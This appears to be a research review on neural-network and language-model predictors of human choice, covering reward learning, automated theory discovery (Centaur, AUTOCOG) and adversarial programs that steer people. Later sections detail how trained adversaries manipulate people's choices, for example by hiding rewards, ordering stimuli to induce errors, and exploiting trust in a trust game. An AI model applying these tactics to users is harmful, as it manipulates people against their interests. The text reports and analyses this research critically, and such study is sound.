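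Kuperwajs and colleagues trained 25 networks of increasing size, until making them larger no longer helped. The largest network predicted the exact square for 41.7% of people's moves, compared with 34.9% for the search model.

The researchers could not find the model's faults by listing its roughly 2.7 million wrong predictions in the test data. Most positions after the opening occurred only once, so a surprising move could show a flaw in the model or a slip by the player. The network learns from many similar positions, so it gives a better estimate of what people usually do in each one. The researchers therefore looked for the positions where the model and the network disagreed most, sorted them by hand, and came up with three possible improvements.

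- People often open in a corner, especially the upper left, although this has no strategic advantage.
- People usually block an opponent who is about to win. The model often missed the threat when it saw an attractive attack elsewhere, because it had dropped the blocking move before examining it.
- People sometimes seem to build or block lines that no longer have room for four pieces. Adding this to the model did not improve its predictions further, so Kuperwajs and colleagues found no evidence for it.

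The first two changes together closed only about a tenth of the gap in fit between the model and the network. Blocking accounted for most of that improvement, and it is hardly a human weakness, because people were behaving more sensibly than the theory predicted.

The network also predicted strong players better than weak ones, because weak players make more unpredictable errors. This makes weak players' mistakes harder to exploit, since an opponent needs to know which mistake is coming to set a trap for it.

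### The standard rule for learning from reward

Many models of how people learn from reward use one rule, which psychologists call the Rescorla–Wagner rule. In computer science, a similar rule is the core of a method called Q-learning, where Q stands for the value of an action:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

The part in brackets is the prediction error. Suppose you expect 0.5 from a slot machine, it pays 1, and your learning rate is 0.2. The prediction error is 0.5, so your new value is 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. If the machine then pays nothing, the error is −0.6 and the value falls to 0.48. The model turns these values into choices with the same kind of formula it uses for gambles, and often includes a tendency to repeat the last choice.

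This simple rule makes three strong predictions. A machine you did not play keeps its old value. A payout of 1 never lowers your estimate of the machine's value. And the past matters only through the current value, so a value of 0.6 has the same effect whether it came from a lucky streak or a slow climb. Researchers have found exceptions to all three.

### How to read a very small network

A recurrent neural network carries information from one choice to the next. Large ones predict well but are hard to interpret. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) showed that networks with only one to four hidden units could outperform more than 30 standard models at predicting animals' choices.

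With one unit, the network's whole memory is a single number. In a task with two options, this number can represent how strongly the animal prefers the left option over the right. Each trial has four possible outcomes, because the animal chooses left or right and is either rewarded or not. For each outcome, researchers can plot the change in preference against the preference beforehand. Where the change is zero, the preference is at a resting point, and repeating the same outcome leaves it there.

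Researchers can compare the resulting diagram with the ones that existing theories imply. The table shows how the preference changes after a choice of left. The Bayesian model assumes that one side is currently better and infers which.

| Event | Standard rule | Bayesian model | Network fitted to one monkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left pays | towards left | towards left | towards left |
| Left does not pay | towards indifference | towards right | towards indifference |

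So this monkey behaved more as the standard rule predicts. But the curves in its diagram bent in ways the rule does not allow, which means its learning rate changed with the strength of its preference.

A network with two units can hold a separate value for each option. Its diagram is a map, with the value of left on one axis and the value of right on the other, and arrows that show where each event moves the animal. Under the standard rule, every arrow runs parallel to an axis, because only the chosen option's value changes. In the monkey's map, the arrows after unpaid choices pointed towards the diagonal, where both options are worth the same. Ji-An and colleagues wrote this as a new rule for choices that do not pay:

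new value = old value + rate × (value of the other option − old value)

Suppose left is worth 0.8, right is worth 0.4 and the learning rate is 0.25. Under the standard rule, three failures in a row on the left lower its value to 0.6, 0.45 and then 0.34, so the animal comes to prefer right. Under the new rule, the same failures lower it to 0.7, 0.63 and then 0.57. It can never drop below 0.4, so the preference for left shrinks but doesn't become a preference for right. When the researchers put this rule into a standard model, it predicted the monkey's choices nearly as well as the two-unit network did.

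People are harder to model this way. Ji-An and colleagues used three earlier datasets with 1,010, 918 and 1,961 participants, but each participant made only 150 to 200 choices, too few to train a separate network from scratch. They therefore trained a large network on everyone's choices, then trained small networks to imitate its predictions for each individual. The best small networks had 5 to 20 units, too many to draw as a map, so they summarised them with regressions instead.

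In the task with three options, the result of one choice changed people's preferences for all three. In a task with four options, a reward sometimes lowered the value people gave to the options they had not chosen. Similarly, after an excellent meal at one restaurant, the place next door might seem less appealing, although nothing about it has changed. Ji-An and colleagues call some of their improvements in prediction numerically modest, and they connect several of the patterns to established principles of learning.

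Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2024) drew two-unit maps for individual people in *Characterizing attractor geometry in human decision making via low-dimensional RNNs*. Their 641 participants played the Horizon Task, in which a person sees four results from two slot machines and then makes either one or six free choices. If someone keeps getting payouts from one machine, their position on the map settles on that machine's line. When the two machines' lines meet at a right angle, a good payout from one machine doesn't change the value of the other. When the lines point in opposite directions, one machine's value falls by as much as the other's rises. The participants varied between these extremes. They also differed in how large a payout had to be to count as good and in how strongly they reacted to larger ones.

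### An equation for expectations

In *Data-driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning in humans*, LaFollette, Yuval and colleagues (2025) looked for a formula instead of a network. Their participants, 455 in one study and 177 in another, watched a factory produce 100 phones, some of them defective. After each phone, they estimated the chance that the next one would work.

The researchers gave an algorithm a list of possible terms, such as the last result, the previous estimate and its powers. The algorithm fitted them to the data and kept only the few that mattered. It could have arrived at the standard rule, but in the first study it produced this:

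change in estimate = 0.11 × result − 0.24 × (estimate)²

The result is 1 for a working phone and 0 for a defective one. The second study gave nearly the same formula, with 0.10 and 0.17. The table compares the first study's formula with the standard rule at a learning rate of 0.2.

| Estimate before | Phone | Standard rule | Discovered formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | works | 44% | 39% |
| 30% | defective | 24% | 28% |
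| 80% | works | 84% | 76% |
| 80% | defective | 64% | 65% |

The third row is odd because good news lowers the estimate. Under the formula, a working phone raises an estimate only if it is below the square root of 0.11/0.24, or about 68%, and lowers any estimate above that. The formula predicts that, in the long run, people would estimate about 64% for a factory that makes 90% working phones and about 21% for one that makes 10%. Participants who were above the 68% threshold and then saw a working phone lowered their estimates by an average of 17 percentage points in the first study and 8.5 in the second.

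Some of that drop is probably regression to the mean. Estimates fluctuate, so a person who has just said 95% will tend to say something lower next time, whatever the phone does. The factory's true rate also never went above 90%, so lowering a very high estimate was often right.

The formula explained about 20% of the variation in how estimates changed in both studies, compared with 14% for the standard rule in the first study and 17% in the second. LaFollette and colleagues then added the formula to models of choice from nine published datasets, and it improved the fit in eight of them, in some cases only slightly. The formula's exact shape is less certain, because the exponent averaged about 1.5 instead of 2 when they let it vary between people.

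### Memory, changing settings and randomness

There is also evidence against the idea that one running value per option sums up the past. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) replaced parts of the standard model with neural networks and tested which parts were necessary. Models predicted a large dataset of human choices well only if they had separate, flexible memories that could hold a detailed record of past events. Two people with the same current value for an option may therefore choose differently because different past events led them to that value.

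Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2025), in *DynamicRL*, kept the standard rule but let a neural network adjust its learning rate, randomness and tendency to repeat choices after every trial. Across eight datasets from people and mice, this predicted choices better than fixed settings did, and almost as well as an unrestricted network. The network that adjusts the settings has its own memory, so the result doesn't show that a single running value is enough to explain the choices. But it resembles the findings for gambles and matrix games, where much of the old formula still held but the parameters assumed to be constant varied with the situation.

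There may not be much more to find in the simplest of these tasks. Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, trained seven kinds of network on 1.27 million trials of the Horizon Task by 1,392 people. Networks given no information about who was playing predicted the first free choice with 81.1% accuracy when it was the only free choice, and 73.1% when five more would follow. A regression with a few parameters was about as accurate, scoring 80.7% and 73.2%.

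Networks that were given the player's identity did somewhat better, at 81.9% and 75.9%. Every network still predicted less accurately when players had more choices left. Luo and colleagues conclude that people's exploration of uncertain options is substantially random. The networks received only the choices and results in the task, so a passing mood or thought might still explain some of that randomness. A shop or an app would usually not have information about those either.

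### What an outsider could control

The findings on matrix games could be useful to someone who writes a contract or a price plan, because that person controls its payoffs. Zhu and colleagues assigned games to people at random, which makes it likely that differences between the games caused the differences in reliability. A company could use their network to rank thousands of possible plans by how often customers would misjudge their best response. But companies have long used deliberately confusing price plans, and mistakes help the designer only when the two sides' interests conflict. In the example matrix, picking A against D leaves you and the other player each 10 points worse off.

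Sellers can also easily control, or at least misstate, how many choices remain. In the Horizon Task, people with only one choice left mostly took the option that looked best so far, while those with six left were more willing to try the one they knew less about. A well-known brand would therefore benefit from making a purchase feel like the last one, as last-chance offers do, though sellers came up with those without a neural network. A new brand would benefit from making the purchase feel like the first of many.

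How anyone could exploit the preference for the upper-left corner is less clear. An opponent in four-in-a-row cannot choose where people make their first move, though a screen designer can choose what to put in that corner. Kuperwajs and colleagues recorded play on the app's board without rearranging it, so they cannot tell whether people would also favor other options placed there.

A company can't set a person's learning rate, or decide whether good news about one option makes another seem worse, but it could estimate such traits from past behaviour and choose its offers accordingly. Luo and colleagues' results suggest that networks have an advantage here, since theirs improved on the simple regression only when given information about who was choosing. This takes a lot of data. In the animal tasks, Ji-An and colleagues needed 500 to 3,000 choices per individual before small networks beat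 the standard models, although pooling data across individuals cut this to 350 in one task. Few shops record that many choices from one customer, but a game or video app may do so within weeks.

Rewards offer the most direct control, because an app or a casino can decide when each one arrives. If the formula of LaFollette and colleagues holds outside the phone task, a reward raises expectations most when they are low and not at all once they reach their maximum. A designer who wanted to keep expectations high with few rewards would give them early and then cut back. Game designers and casinos already ration rewards, but a program could time each one using a person's past choices. In laboratory tasks, programs have used such control to push people towards a particular option.

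## Can AI systems turn these patterns into theories without human theorists?

Neural networks made the predictions in these studies, but people still had to turn them into theories. Kuperwajs and colleagues sorted board positions by hand to work out where their search model went wrong. Since 2025, researchers have given language models more of this work, and in 2026 one system ran the whole cycle, from designing experiments to revising theories. Its theories predicted the choices of new participants, but they closely resemble ideas psychologists already had.

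### Which errors are worth explaining

Kuperwajs and colleagues looked for errors in their model by comparing it with a network, because many of the largest gaps between a theory and raw data are due to chance. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) had already proposed this kind of comparison in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*. They call it scientific regret minimisation because it counts only the errors that a theory could have avoided.

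Suppose f is the true share of people who choose an option, g is the theory's prediction, and y is the share in the data, which differs from f by random noise with variance σ². Then, on average,

(y − g)² = (f − g)² + σ²

If a network predicts n, and its errors are unrelated to the theory's, then on average

(n − g)² = (f − g)² + (n − f)²

A theory's mistakes are easier to see by comparing it with the network than with the data once the network's typical error is smaller than the sampling noise. Suppose a theory is typically off by 5 percentage points, and 25 people answer each problem and split about evenly. Sampling noise is then about 10 points. The squared gap between theory and data averages 25 + 100 = 125, and the theory's mistakes account for a fifth of it. If the network is typically off by 4 points, the squared gap between theory and network averages 25 + 16 = 41, and the theory's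 mistakes account for about three-fifths. The method can't reveal a mistake that the network shares with the theory.

Agrawal and colleagues tried this on 15 million answers from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whom a driverless car should kill in an unavoidable crash. Their theory assigned a value to each kind of person or animal. Each side's score was the sum of its values, minus penalties if saving that side required the car to swerve or if its pedestrians were crossing illegally.

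The largest gap between theory and data came from a dilemma that 649 people answered. A car is heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, but could hit a dog and three cats instead. In the data, 99.4% of people chose to kill the humans, while the theory predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11% and 26% made that choice, so the 99.4% figure was almost certainly a fault in the data. A theorist who trusted it would have tried to explain why people chose to save the animals.

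The largest gaps between the theory's predictions and the network's were more useful. They came from dilemmas in which the car could spare a human who was crossing illegally only by swerving into an animal that was crossing legally. In one of these, the theory added up its two penalties and predicted that 70% of people would choose to kill the human. The network predicted 27%, and the actual figure was 30%. The researchers added a rule that people save humans over animals regardless of the penalties. After four rounds of such changes, the theory correctly predicted 76.8% of decisions, up from 75.6% and level with the network.

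The revised theory also implied some less obvious effects, which Agrawal and colleagues tested on new participants after publishing their predictions. People chose to save a criminal over a dog 11 to 28 percentage points less often than they chose to save other humans over a dog. They also held illegal crossing against children less when no adult was with them. Of 38 statistical tests in three experiments, 36 came out as predicted. The effects were not entirely new to science, since psychologists and sociologists had long studied how people deny criminals full human status.

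The method had two bottlenecks. Each new task needed a dataset large enough to train a network, and a person had to look through the errors to find a pattern.

### One predictor for many experiments

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tackled the first bottleneck in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* by training one model on many tasks. They rewrote the records of 160 psychological experiments as ordinary text, with one transcript per participant. Each transcript gives the instructions, then what the person saw, which key they pressed and what they won on each trial. The collection, Psych-101, contains 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in tasks that range from gambles and slot machines to memory tests.

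The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, by continuing its training on these transcripts. They left the original parameters unchanged and added a small set of new ones, amounting to 0.15% of the total. They trained these to predict only the participants' responses, not the surrounding text. Training took about five days on a single high-end graphics processor. They named the result Centaur.

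On participants whose data was not used in training, Centaur's average score was equivalent to giving the choice people made a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for specialised psychological models and 56% for Llama without fine-tuning. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. Part of this lead arose because Centaur could adapt to a person's earlier choices, while each specialised model had to use one set of parameters for everybody. Psychologists normally fit such models to each individual, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*.

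Centaur also predicted choices in some tasks that are not in Psych-101, including a familiar task retold with magic carpets instead of spaceships, a slot-machine task with three machines, and logic questions based on a law school admission test. Researchers can therefore use Centaur as the reference predictor for an experiment that is far too small to train a network on.

### Choosing between products

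Binz and colleagues demonstrated this on an older experiment with fewer than 100 participants, who repeatedly judged which of two fictitious products was better. Four experts had approved or rejected each product, and participants knew the experts were 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% reliable. The original study considered whether people add up the approvals weighted by reliability, count them (equal weighting, or tallying), or follow the most reliable expert who rated the two products differently (take-the-best).

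The researchers asked DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason step by step, to explain the participants' choices. It produced several explanations, and the researchers picked one that combined two of the known rules of thumb: people count approvals and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had considered this combination before. They wrote it as a formula, which fitted the choices better than any of the three original strategies.

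They measured fit with the Akaike information criterion (AIC):

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters, and L is the probability the fitted model assigns to the choices people made. Lower scores are better, and each extra parameter adds 2 points to the score. DeepSeek-R1's rule scored 181.7, still far worse than Centaur's 72.5.

Binz and colleagues then looked at the ten choices where Centaur's advantage over the rule was largest. In all ten, people had chosen the product that had fewer approvals but was approved by a more reliable expert. In one, experts 1 and 4 approved product A, experts 2, 3 and 4 approved product B, and the participant chose A.

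| Strategy | Score of A | Score of B | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals weighted by reliability | 1.5 | 2.1 | B |
| Count of approvals | 2 | 3 | B |
| Take-the-best (weights 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125) | 1.125 | 0.875 | A |
| DeepSeek-R1's rule | 2 | 3 | B |
| Weighted average, s = 0.9 | 1.21 | 1.09 | A |

The last row shows the researchers' solution, a weighted average of the two rules. Take-the-best, previously used only to break ties, gets a weight of s, and the count of approvals gets a weight of 1 − s, where s differs between people. In this problem, the formula predicts that anyone with s above 0.8 will prefer A. It fits on one line and scored 71.7, slightly better than Centaur.

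The discovery is modest, however. Averaging the two rules gives a weighted sum in which the four experts' weights are 1, 1 − 0.5s, 1 − 0.75s and 1 − 0.875s. With s at 0.3, these are 1, 0.85, 0.78 and 0.74, which is close to proportional to the experts' reliabilities. So people still seem to add up weighted approvals, but they differ in how strongly they favour the best expert. The researchers also revised and scored the formula on the same participants' answers, and AIC penalises extra parameters but not the number of formulas tried.

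### Automating the revisions

In this case study, people still chose the explanation, inspected the errors and rewrote the formula. Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025), who call human error inspection the "method of staring", used another language model, Qwen3-32B, for these steps in *Automated scientific minimization of regret*. Their system, ASMR, starts with a simple strategy written as a short program and fits it to each participant. It then selects the choices that Centaur predicts clearly better than the program does and sends them to Qwen3, along with the program and a description of the experiment. Qwen3 rewrites the program, and the cycle repeats.

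The team used the same product choices and ran ten searches from each of the three original strategies. After five rounds, the programs had an average AIC of 80.72, and the best scored 71.73, equal to the result people had reached with Centaur's help. Many of the programs also used much the same idea, giving extra weight to the most reliable expert. The whole process can run on one graphics processor.

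ASMR therefore shows that a language model can do the theorist's part of regret minimisation, at least when choices depend on eight yes-or-no ratings. Binz, Rmus and colleagues recruited no new participants, so their results do not show that the theories hold for other people. A system of this kind also cannot detect errors that a theory shares with the reference predictor, in this case Centaur.

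### Closing the loop

*Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes AUTOCOG, a system that runs new experiments to decide between theories and does not use a reference predictor. Researchers specify the task, the range of allowed experiments and two starting theories. Each theory has a description in words and a program that makes choices. The system then uses a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to repeat four steps.

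1. Design. For each theory, the language model proposes an experiment in which that theory should beat its rival, and a way to measure the difference. The system simulates both theories to check that 25 participants would be enough to tell them apart.

2. Collect. The system runs each experiment online with 25 people, who earn $0.80 each for six to eight minutes.

3. Compare. The system simulates people who follow each theory and compares them with the real participants in all the experiments so far. The language model then judges which theory is weaker and why.

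4. Revise. The language model rewrites the weaker theory in up to ten attempts, and the system keeps the version that best matches all the data.

A run of five cycles needs ten experiments and 250 people, whose pay comes to $200.

Language models are trained on a lot of psychology, so AUTOCOG might propose textbook theories whatever people do. To test this, Jagadish and colleagues replaced the human participants with simulated ones that followed odd rules. AUTOCOG identified four of the rules within five cycles: alternating between the options, repeating the same choice, choosing at random and following the least reliable expert. Two others, relying on a single expert and choosing against the majority, took up to 20 cycles. So the system can get beyond textbook theories, but unfamiliar ones may take longer to find. Noise also made rules harder to recover. In a separate test with the three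 standard strategies, a language model rated how closely the recovered rules matched the true ones on a scale from 0 to 1. The average fell from 0.70 without noise to 0.53 when three-quarters of the choices were random.

The first run with people used the same kind of yes-or-no ratings as the older product experiment. The winning theory weights each expert by their reliability raised to a power that differs from person to person. Varying this one number covers all three standard strategies. At a power of 0, all experts count equally, and at 1 they count in proportion to their reliability. At 5, with reliabilities of 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%, the best expert's weight is 0.59 and the other three add up to 0.57, so even together they can't outvote the best expert.

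The theory also predicted choices in the older experiment, whose data AUTOCOG had not used. Its mean squared error there was 0.038, compared with 0.054 for the best of the three standard strategies. This is better evidence than ASMR provided, because both the people and the product pairs were new. But Jagadish and colleagues point out that two earlier projects, including the work with Centaur, had already found similar models.

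The second run allowed ratings on a scale, such as 0 to 5. It produced two theories that fitted equally well, one in which people treat a rating as either good enough or not, and another in which each extra point matters less than the one before. The researchers chose the second because the first predicted splits close to 50–50 for more than half of the product pairs, so the result still depended on human judgement.

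They then published three predictions and recruited new participants to test them.

- When the new theory and an older one predicted different choices, people sided with the new theory more often, by 26 to 36 percentage points depending on the older theory.
- People preferred an advantage of one point low on the scale (1 against 0) to an equal advantage high on the scale (5 against 4) in 58% of choices, where chance would give 50%.
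- Adding the same number of points to all the ratings should weaken people's preference. The share who chose the expected product fell from 77.4% to 74.5%, a difference barely distinguishable from zero.

The last test is the closest to something a seller could do, such as moving the zero point of a rating scale, and it produced the weakest effect.

Jagadish and colleagues call the pattern a new fact about how people decide, but note that it echoes prospect theory, in which each additional unit of gain or loss also matters less. Economists have also long modeled people as forming a subjective value for each attribute of a product. The finding corrects the three standard strategies for this task, none of which implies diminishing returns. But it applies a decades-old idea to expert ratings, and marketers would probably not be surprised that shoppers prefer a product without a terrible score.

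AUTOCOG could not have found anything much stranger. Its designers let it vary only the number of experts, their reliability, the rating scale and the ratings, so it could not test whether people respond to the colour of the screen or the time of day. It also selects theories for matching behaviour, not for being unfamiliar, though Jagadish and colleagues suggest that a later system could aim for variety. A wider search would need more participants, but at these prices that is not a major obstacle.

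### Prediction is getting cheaper

The predictors also take little computing power to train. Oh and Gobet (2026) trained 14 models on Psych-101 for *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, each in 3 to 49 hours on a single graphics processor. With enough added parameters, a 0.6-billion-parameter model predicted new participants in familiar experiments as well as the 70-billion-parameter original. Training on human choices mattered about ten times as much as model size.

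Larger models did predict clearly better across 18 experiments that were not in the training data, and only three of the 14 models beat an ordinary language model with 14 billion parameters and no training on choices. A small model is therefore enough to predict behaviour in a task that psychologists have already studied heavily. For a new kind of offer, a large general-purpose model may be a better starting point, or one could collect new data. Oh and Gobet released their code and models. They acknowledge that such models could be misused, but argue that the abstract laboratory tasks in the training data limit the risk.

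### Does it matter that Centaur explains nothing?

Many cognitive scientists object to calling Centaur a model of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) argues that it models behaviour without cognition, because it could learn almost any regular pattern, including ones that no human shows. A serious theory of memory rules out some patterns, such as people remembering long lists better than short ones, but Centaur's design does not. *Centaur: A model without a theory* (Bowers and colleagues, 2025) found that Centaur behaves in wildly implausible ways when given absurd instructions or a simple variation on an experiment. Its short-term memory and reaction times also differ considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*.

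A model may fit people's choices well without being trained on them. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models a description of one reward-learning task from the Centaur study. Some of these models fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, despite having no specific training on the task.

These are strong objections to Centaur as an explanation, but they matter less to a seller, who can use a pattern without understanding it. In *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026) describe Centaur as only continuing stories about experiments, but they accept that its predictions may become more accurate. If an ordinary language model can do nearly as well, as Da Pelo and colleagues found in their task, the seller's job is easier still.

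Relying on predictions in unfamiliar situations is riskier without a known mechanism, because a theory gives some reason to expect a pattern to continue there. But a seller who can test offers on real customers needs a theory less.

*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (Xie and Zhu, 2025) reports that Centaur kept much of its accuracy with most of the task information removed, and raises the possibility that it relies on shortcuts. This would be a more serious problem for someone trying to influence choices than for someone only trying to predict them. A model that predicts someone will press J because they pressed J the last five times may be right most of the time, but it makes the same prediction whatever the offer, so it can't help anyone decide which offer to make.

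In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested Centaur on four tasks. They deleted the instructions or replaced them with an order to always answer J. Centaur did not follow the order and still predicted human choices better than the specialised models in all four tasks. When they left only the sequence of past choices, it did better than those models in two. But it predicted best with the full transcript, so it was using some of the information they had removed.

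Oh and Gobet ran a broader test on eight of their own models and 27 experiments. Removing the instructions reduced the models' advantage over chance by only 16%. When the researchers also replaced what participants saw and won with vague phrases such as "some points", the models did worse than chance. Their predictions therefore depended heavily on the content of the options and results, which a seller controls. The size of the drop is harder to interpret, because a model without useful information should perform at chance. Doing worse suggests that the unfamiliar wording disrupted the predictions of models trained on complete transcripts.

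Planning several moves ahead poses a further problem. In the usual tests, Centaur is given the person's actual choices before it predicts the next one. When it simulates a whole session, it has to build on its own earlier choices. Namazova and colleagues had it play a game with two slot machines, one paying out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and swapped the odds after 50 rounds. People and animals usually switch machines within several rounds of such a change. Centaur switched only weakly on average, and in some runs it never did.

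Unlike people, Centaur also did not explore more in the Horizon Task when it had more choices left. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur explored about as much as people in that task and earned similar rewards, but the two teams measured different features of its behaviour. A model can match people's average winnings without reproducing how their choices change with the number of rounds left.

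These errors do little harm if a seller makes one offer at a time and updates the model with each customer's real response. They matter much more if a program practises on a simulated customer over hundreds of steps. A program that practised on Centaur might learn that a few early rewards keep people loyal permanently, and then fail with real people, who leave when the rewards stop.

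## Can a learned model of choice be used to steer people?

A program trained on a simulated person can steer real people, at least in short laboratory games. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) demonstrated this with three experiments in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. They trained one network to imitate how people choose, then trained a second program to push that network towards a target. In the clearest test, 157 new people chose between two options while the second program decided which choices would be rewarded. They picked the option it was steering them towards 70% of the time, although it had to assign the same number of rewards to both.

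### How to train an adversary

The method has four steps.

1. Researchers record people doing an ordinary version of a task, in which nobody is trying to steer them.

2. They fit a recurrent neural network to these records. After each choice, the network takes in what the person chose, whether it paid, and what is now on the screen, and predicts the next choice. This network is the learner model.

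3. They freeze the learner model and train another program, the adversary, against it. The adversary decides which rewards or images the learner model receives, and it earns points when the learner model does what the designer wants. It finds out by trial and error which decisions earn the most points over a whole game, an approach known as reinforcement learning.

4. They run the adversary on new people. The learner model now makes no choices of its own. It takes in each choice the person makes, so its memory sums up that person's history, and the adversary uses this summary to decide what the person encounters next.

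An adversary could in principle learn directly from people, but it would need far too many of them. For the two-option task, Dezfouli and colleagues tried 18 combinations of training settings for up to 900,000 steps each, and compared the results in batches of 2,000 simulated games. A learner model responds immediately, and researchers can reuse it to train adversaries with other aims. It can also be very small. *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, by Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, lists learner networks with ten units for the two-option task, eight for a test of self-control and three for a trust game.

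The adversary had finished training before any of the participants played, and during the game it only kept track of what each person had done. CSIRO's *AI's influence on human decision making* (2021), a press release from the Australian research agency that led the study, describes a machine that gained insights from participants' responses as they played, which could wrongly suggest that it learned people's weaknesses during the game.

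### Placing rewards where people don't see them

In the two-option task, people chose 100 times between a square on the left and one on the right. A smiley face meant they won a cent, and a sad face meant they won nothing. Before each choice, the adversary set separately whether each side would give a reward. People saw the result only for the side they picked. Over the game, the adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each side.

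This rule restricts the adversary less than it seems to, because a reward on the side a person doesn't pick has no effect on them. If the adversary assigns its 25 rewards for the non-target side to rounds in which the person has only a 10% chance of picking that side, the person will see about two or three of them. If it assigns the target's 25 rewards to rounds in which the person has an 80% chance of picking the target, they will see about 20, so the target will look far more generous even though both sides have the same number of rewards.

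The learner model was trained on the records of 484 people in an earlier study. When the adversary played against this model, 76.4% of choices went to the target option. When it played against 157 new people recruited on Mechanical Turk, 70% did, well above the 50% one might expect when both options have equal rewards.

To see how it did this, Dezfouli and colleagues looked at games between the adversary and the learner model. They found several tactics:

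- The adversary opened with a run of rewards on the target side. Once the player had settled there, it used up the other side's rewards.
- After the opening run, it rewarded the target only some of the time. This hardly changed the player's preference and saved rewards for later.
- When the player tried the other side, it briefly made the target pay more often to bring them back.
- One simulated player tended to return to the target straight after an unrewarded try of the other side. The adversary assigned the other side's reward to the round just after such a try, when the player was likely to have left.

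The researchers illustrate these tactics with two simulated games, so it is unclear how much each one contributed to the 70%.

Most of the tactics would be familiar to animal trainers and casino operators. Psychologists have known for decades that a habit can survive on occasional rewards. Hiding the other side's rewards is less familiar, but a shop that had to discount two brands equally often could do something similar by discounting the one it didn't want to sell just after its regular customers had stocked up. The adversary's advantage was that it could time each reward based on one person's recent choices.

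The experiment is better evidence that the adversary could control people's choices than that it harmed them. Always picking the target would earn 25 rewards, the same as always picking the other side. Preferring the target was therefore not in itself a mistake, although people did miss rewards that the adversary had hidden from them. The 50% baseline also doesn't show whether a skilled human could have steered people equally well, which the Choice Engineering Competition was designed to test.

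### A strategy for people fails on a textbook learner

Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, the standard rule for learning from reward. They fitted a learner model to choices from 1,000 simulated Q-learners, then trained the adversary against that model. Without being given the rule, the adversary got actual Q-learners to pick the target 73.4% of the time, about as good as an earlier result by researchers who knew the rule.

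It used a different strategy from the adversary for people. In the first half of the game, it gave the target a few rewards and the other side none, which was enough to keep the chance of choosing the target at around 70 to 80%. Towards the end, it used up the other side's rewards while rewarding the target more often to cancel their effect.

The researchers then swapped the two adversaries. The table shows how often each simulated player picked the target.

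| Adversary trained against | Played against model of people | Played against model of Q-learners |
|---|---|---|
| Model of people | 76.4% | 55.2% |
| Model of Q-learners | 58.1% | 73.8% |

Against the model of people, an adversary built for Q-learners gained only 8 points over an even split, while the adversary built for people gained 26. So the patterns that the learner model captured and Q-learning did not were useful for steering choices as well as predicting them. This is some of the best evidence that a learned model can reveal ways to steer people that a standard theory would miss.

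The comparison has two limitations. First, every number in the table comes from simulations, and the study didn't test the Q-learning adversary on real people. Second, the Q-learners used fixed settings from an earlier paper. A psychological model fitted to the 484 people, perhaps with a tendency to alternate or repeat choices, might have produced an adversary that came closer to the learned one.

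### Inducing errors and building trust

The second experiment used a go/no-go task, which tests how well people hold back a response. They press the space bar for a common image, such as an orange circle, but not for a rare one, such as a blue triangle. Of the 350 images, 35 were the rare kind. The adversary could change only the order of the images, and it received no information about the person's responses.

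People made 11.7 errors on average with the adversary's order and 9.5 with a random order, a 23% increase that raised the error rate only from about 2.7% to 3.3%. Dezfouli and colleagues argue that any significant change is an achievement in such a simple task. They trained the learner model on data from 770 people and tested the adversary on 139 others, keeping only people who made fewer than 32 errors in both groups. The result applies to fairly careful participants, and it may understate the effect if the adversary's order pushed some people over the limit.

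The adversary put more of the rare images towards the end, when people were more likely to press the key by mistake. It did not put all of them there, because people would then have needed to stay alert only briefly. People make a similar error when they click through a series of harmless pop-ups and then accept one they meant to refuse.

The third experiment was a trust game with ten rounds. In each round, the person received 20 units and could invest any of them with a trustee. The experimenter tripled the investment, and the trustee decided how much to return. For example, if the person invests 10 units, they keep 10 and the trustee receives 30. If the trustee then returns 10, both end the round with 20. If the trustee returns nothing, the person ends with 10 and the trustee with 30.

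Here the adversary played the trustee. Dezfouli and colleagues first recorded 232 people who received random repayments. They used the learner model trained on these data to train two adversaries, one to earn as much as possible and the other to make the two players' total earnings equal. They tested the first on 209 new people and the second on 155.

The selfish adversary earned significantly more than the random trustee or the fair adversary. It began with high repayments, cut them sharply once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. If someone invested very little early on, it returned up to 75% to encourage them. Ponzi schemes also pay their early investors well, so the adversary rediscovered an old technique. The harm is clearer than in the two-option task, because people lost money they could have kept.

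The fair adversary used the same model of how people respond as the selfish one. It also had to steer people, because someone who invests only 4 units keeps 16 while the trustee has at most 12, so no repayment can equalize their earnings. It repaid generously in the early rounds to get people to invest more, then made repayments more proportional to the investment. The gap in earnings was smaller than with either the random trustee or the selfish adversary.

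### When the learner model is wrong

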